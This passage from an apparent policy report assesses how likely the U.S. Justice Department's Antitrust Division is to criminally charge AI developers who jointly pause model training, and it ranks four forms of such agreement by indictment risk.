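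The Division may have fewer people willing or able to take on a difficult case. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* describes how both antitrust agencies have lost experienced staff. Months before he left, the Division's chief said that applicants no longer needed the substantial record once required, which he presented as good news for young lawyers. Less experienced lawyers would probably be slower to recommend a case against several of the world's richest companies. But the effect is hard to measure, and the Division still indicted the container makers in October 2025 and had one of them arrested at a Paris airport six months later.

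A civil suit would also give the Division most of what it wanted at less risk. The Division would give up only the power to punish, which would matter more if the developers had lied or continued the halt despite an order.

### Reasons for the Division to charge

Political hostility could outweigh some of these considerations. President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX," according to Tom's Hardware. An official who agreed with him would doubt the developers' sincerity from the start and look for another motive.

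Such an official would also have a say in the decision. *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Woodward defended appointees' role in antitrust enforcement and said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. Hesitant staff might therefore be unable to stop a case their superiors wanted. But superiors can also protect companies. PYMNTS's *Stanley Woodward Reportedly Assumes Leadership of DOJ Antitrust Division* cites a trade publication's account that Woodward played a leading role in approving Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of a competitor, Juniper Networks. A developer with friends in the administration might reasonably expect similar help, at least as long as the president did not criticize its pause.

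Evidence of private gain would make a case much more attractive to prosecutors. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. A halt that cut spending on training could make a company look more profitable just before its executives could sell shares, so prosecutors would ask for the bankers' presentations as well as the safety reports. The timing does not show that anyone proposed a slowdown for this reason, and investors might well pay less for a company that had stopped building new models.

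Harm to smaller rivals would be another warning sign. Assefi said that the container makers planned a "war" on small independent factories that undercut their prices, and the doctors' case became criminal after an attack on an outsider. AI developers already face suspicion on this point. In Project Glasswing, according to aicentral, Anthropic gives members of a consortium access to an unreleased model so that they can find security flaws in critical infrastructure. An analysis in ProMarket argued in April that the arrangement could violate Section 1 and that AI companies had exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting access. Glasswing does not limit training, but if the participants in a halt also shared such a model only with one another, a company outside the group could say that both their market power and their private technology put it at a disadvantage.

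The harm that officials emphasize also matters. In the container case, they repeatedly said that Americans "paid more and waited longer." A halt would make customers wait longer for better models. If the price of existing models also rose during the halt, prosecutors could claim both harms, and the case would look more like the container case.

### What antitrust lawyers predict

Former Division officials such as David Lawrence and Roger Alford disagree about how the law treats safety agreements between developers. Their reported comments address which agreements are lawful, not whether anyone should be imprisoned for making one, and they do not predict criminal charges.

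Defense lawyers have been similarly careful. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller is writing about safety work in general, so this is compatible with Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which is less encouraging about an actual slowdown and doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court considered a naked restraint. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that aggressive private plaintiffs might sue over measures that regulators would accept, but does not discuss indictments. The experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce debated exemptions and guidance, though one wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies.

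This silence is weak evidence that specialists consider prosecution unlikely, since lawyers who expected indictments would have a good commercial reason to warn their clients. But the specialists were mostly writing about proposals, and a signed agreement might alarm them much more.

### The four forms ranked by risk of indictment

The following order is this report's judgment, based on the cases and the officials' statements, and no court or prosecutor has endorsed it. This order applies only if developers have adopted each form and the Division knows what they did.

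1. Form D, a halt with hidden terms, is by far the most likely to lead to an indictment. If the hidden terms concerned prices or customers and prosecutors had documents or a cooperating company, charges would be more likely than not. Neither novelty nor the safety motive would give the Division much reason to hold back.
2. Form C, the signed and verified halt, is unlikely to lead to an indictment, but the possibility is serious enough that executives should not ignore it. Prosecutors could easily prove the agreement and would have a respectable argument that it is illegal per se. They would more probably sue to end it, because a criminal case would be novel and hard to win before a jury. The risk would rise sharply if the companies kept going after an official warning or if their messages showed that they expected to profit.
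3. Form B, with one auditor, is very unlikely to lead to an indictment. The government would have to prove an understanding behind the separate contracts, and the auditor's findings would give each pause an independent reason. An automatic duty to stop when a rival fails a test would bring the risk close to that of form C, especially if the developers designed that duty together.
4. Form A, with parallel public pledges, carries only a remote risk. It lacks the agreement that every Section 1 case requires, and a prosecution based on public statements alone would probably never reach a jury. A secret promise between two of the companies would move it above form B, and possibly above form C.

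The gap in prosecution risk between forms D and C is much wider than the gaps between the lower-risk forms, because prosecutors have charged secret agreements on prices and customers many times and have never publicly charged anyone over a safety halt. The order of forms B and C is less certain. A published form C agreement with a short time limit and a business review letter would be safer than a form B arrangement in which the developers had privately negotiated the auditor's thresholds.
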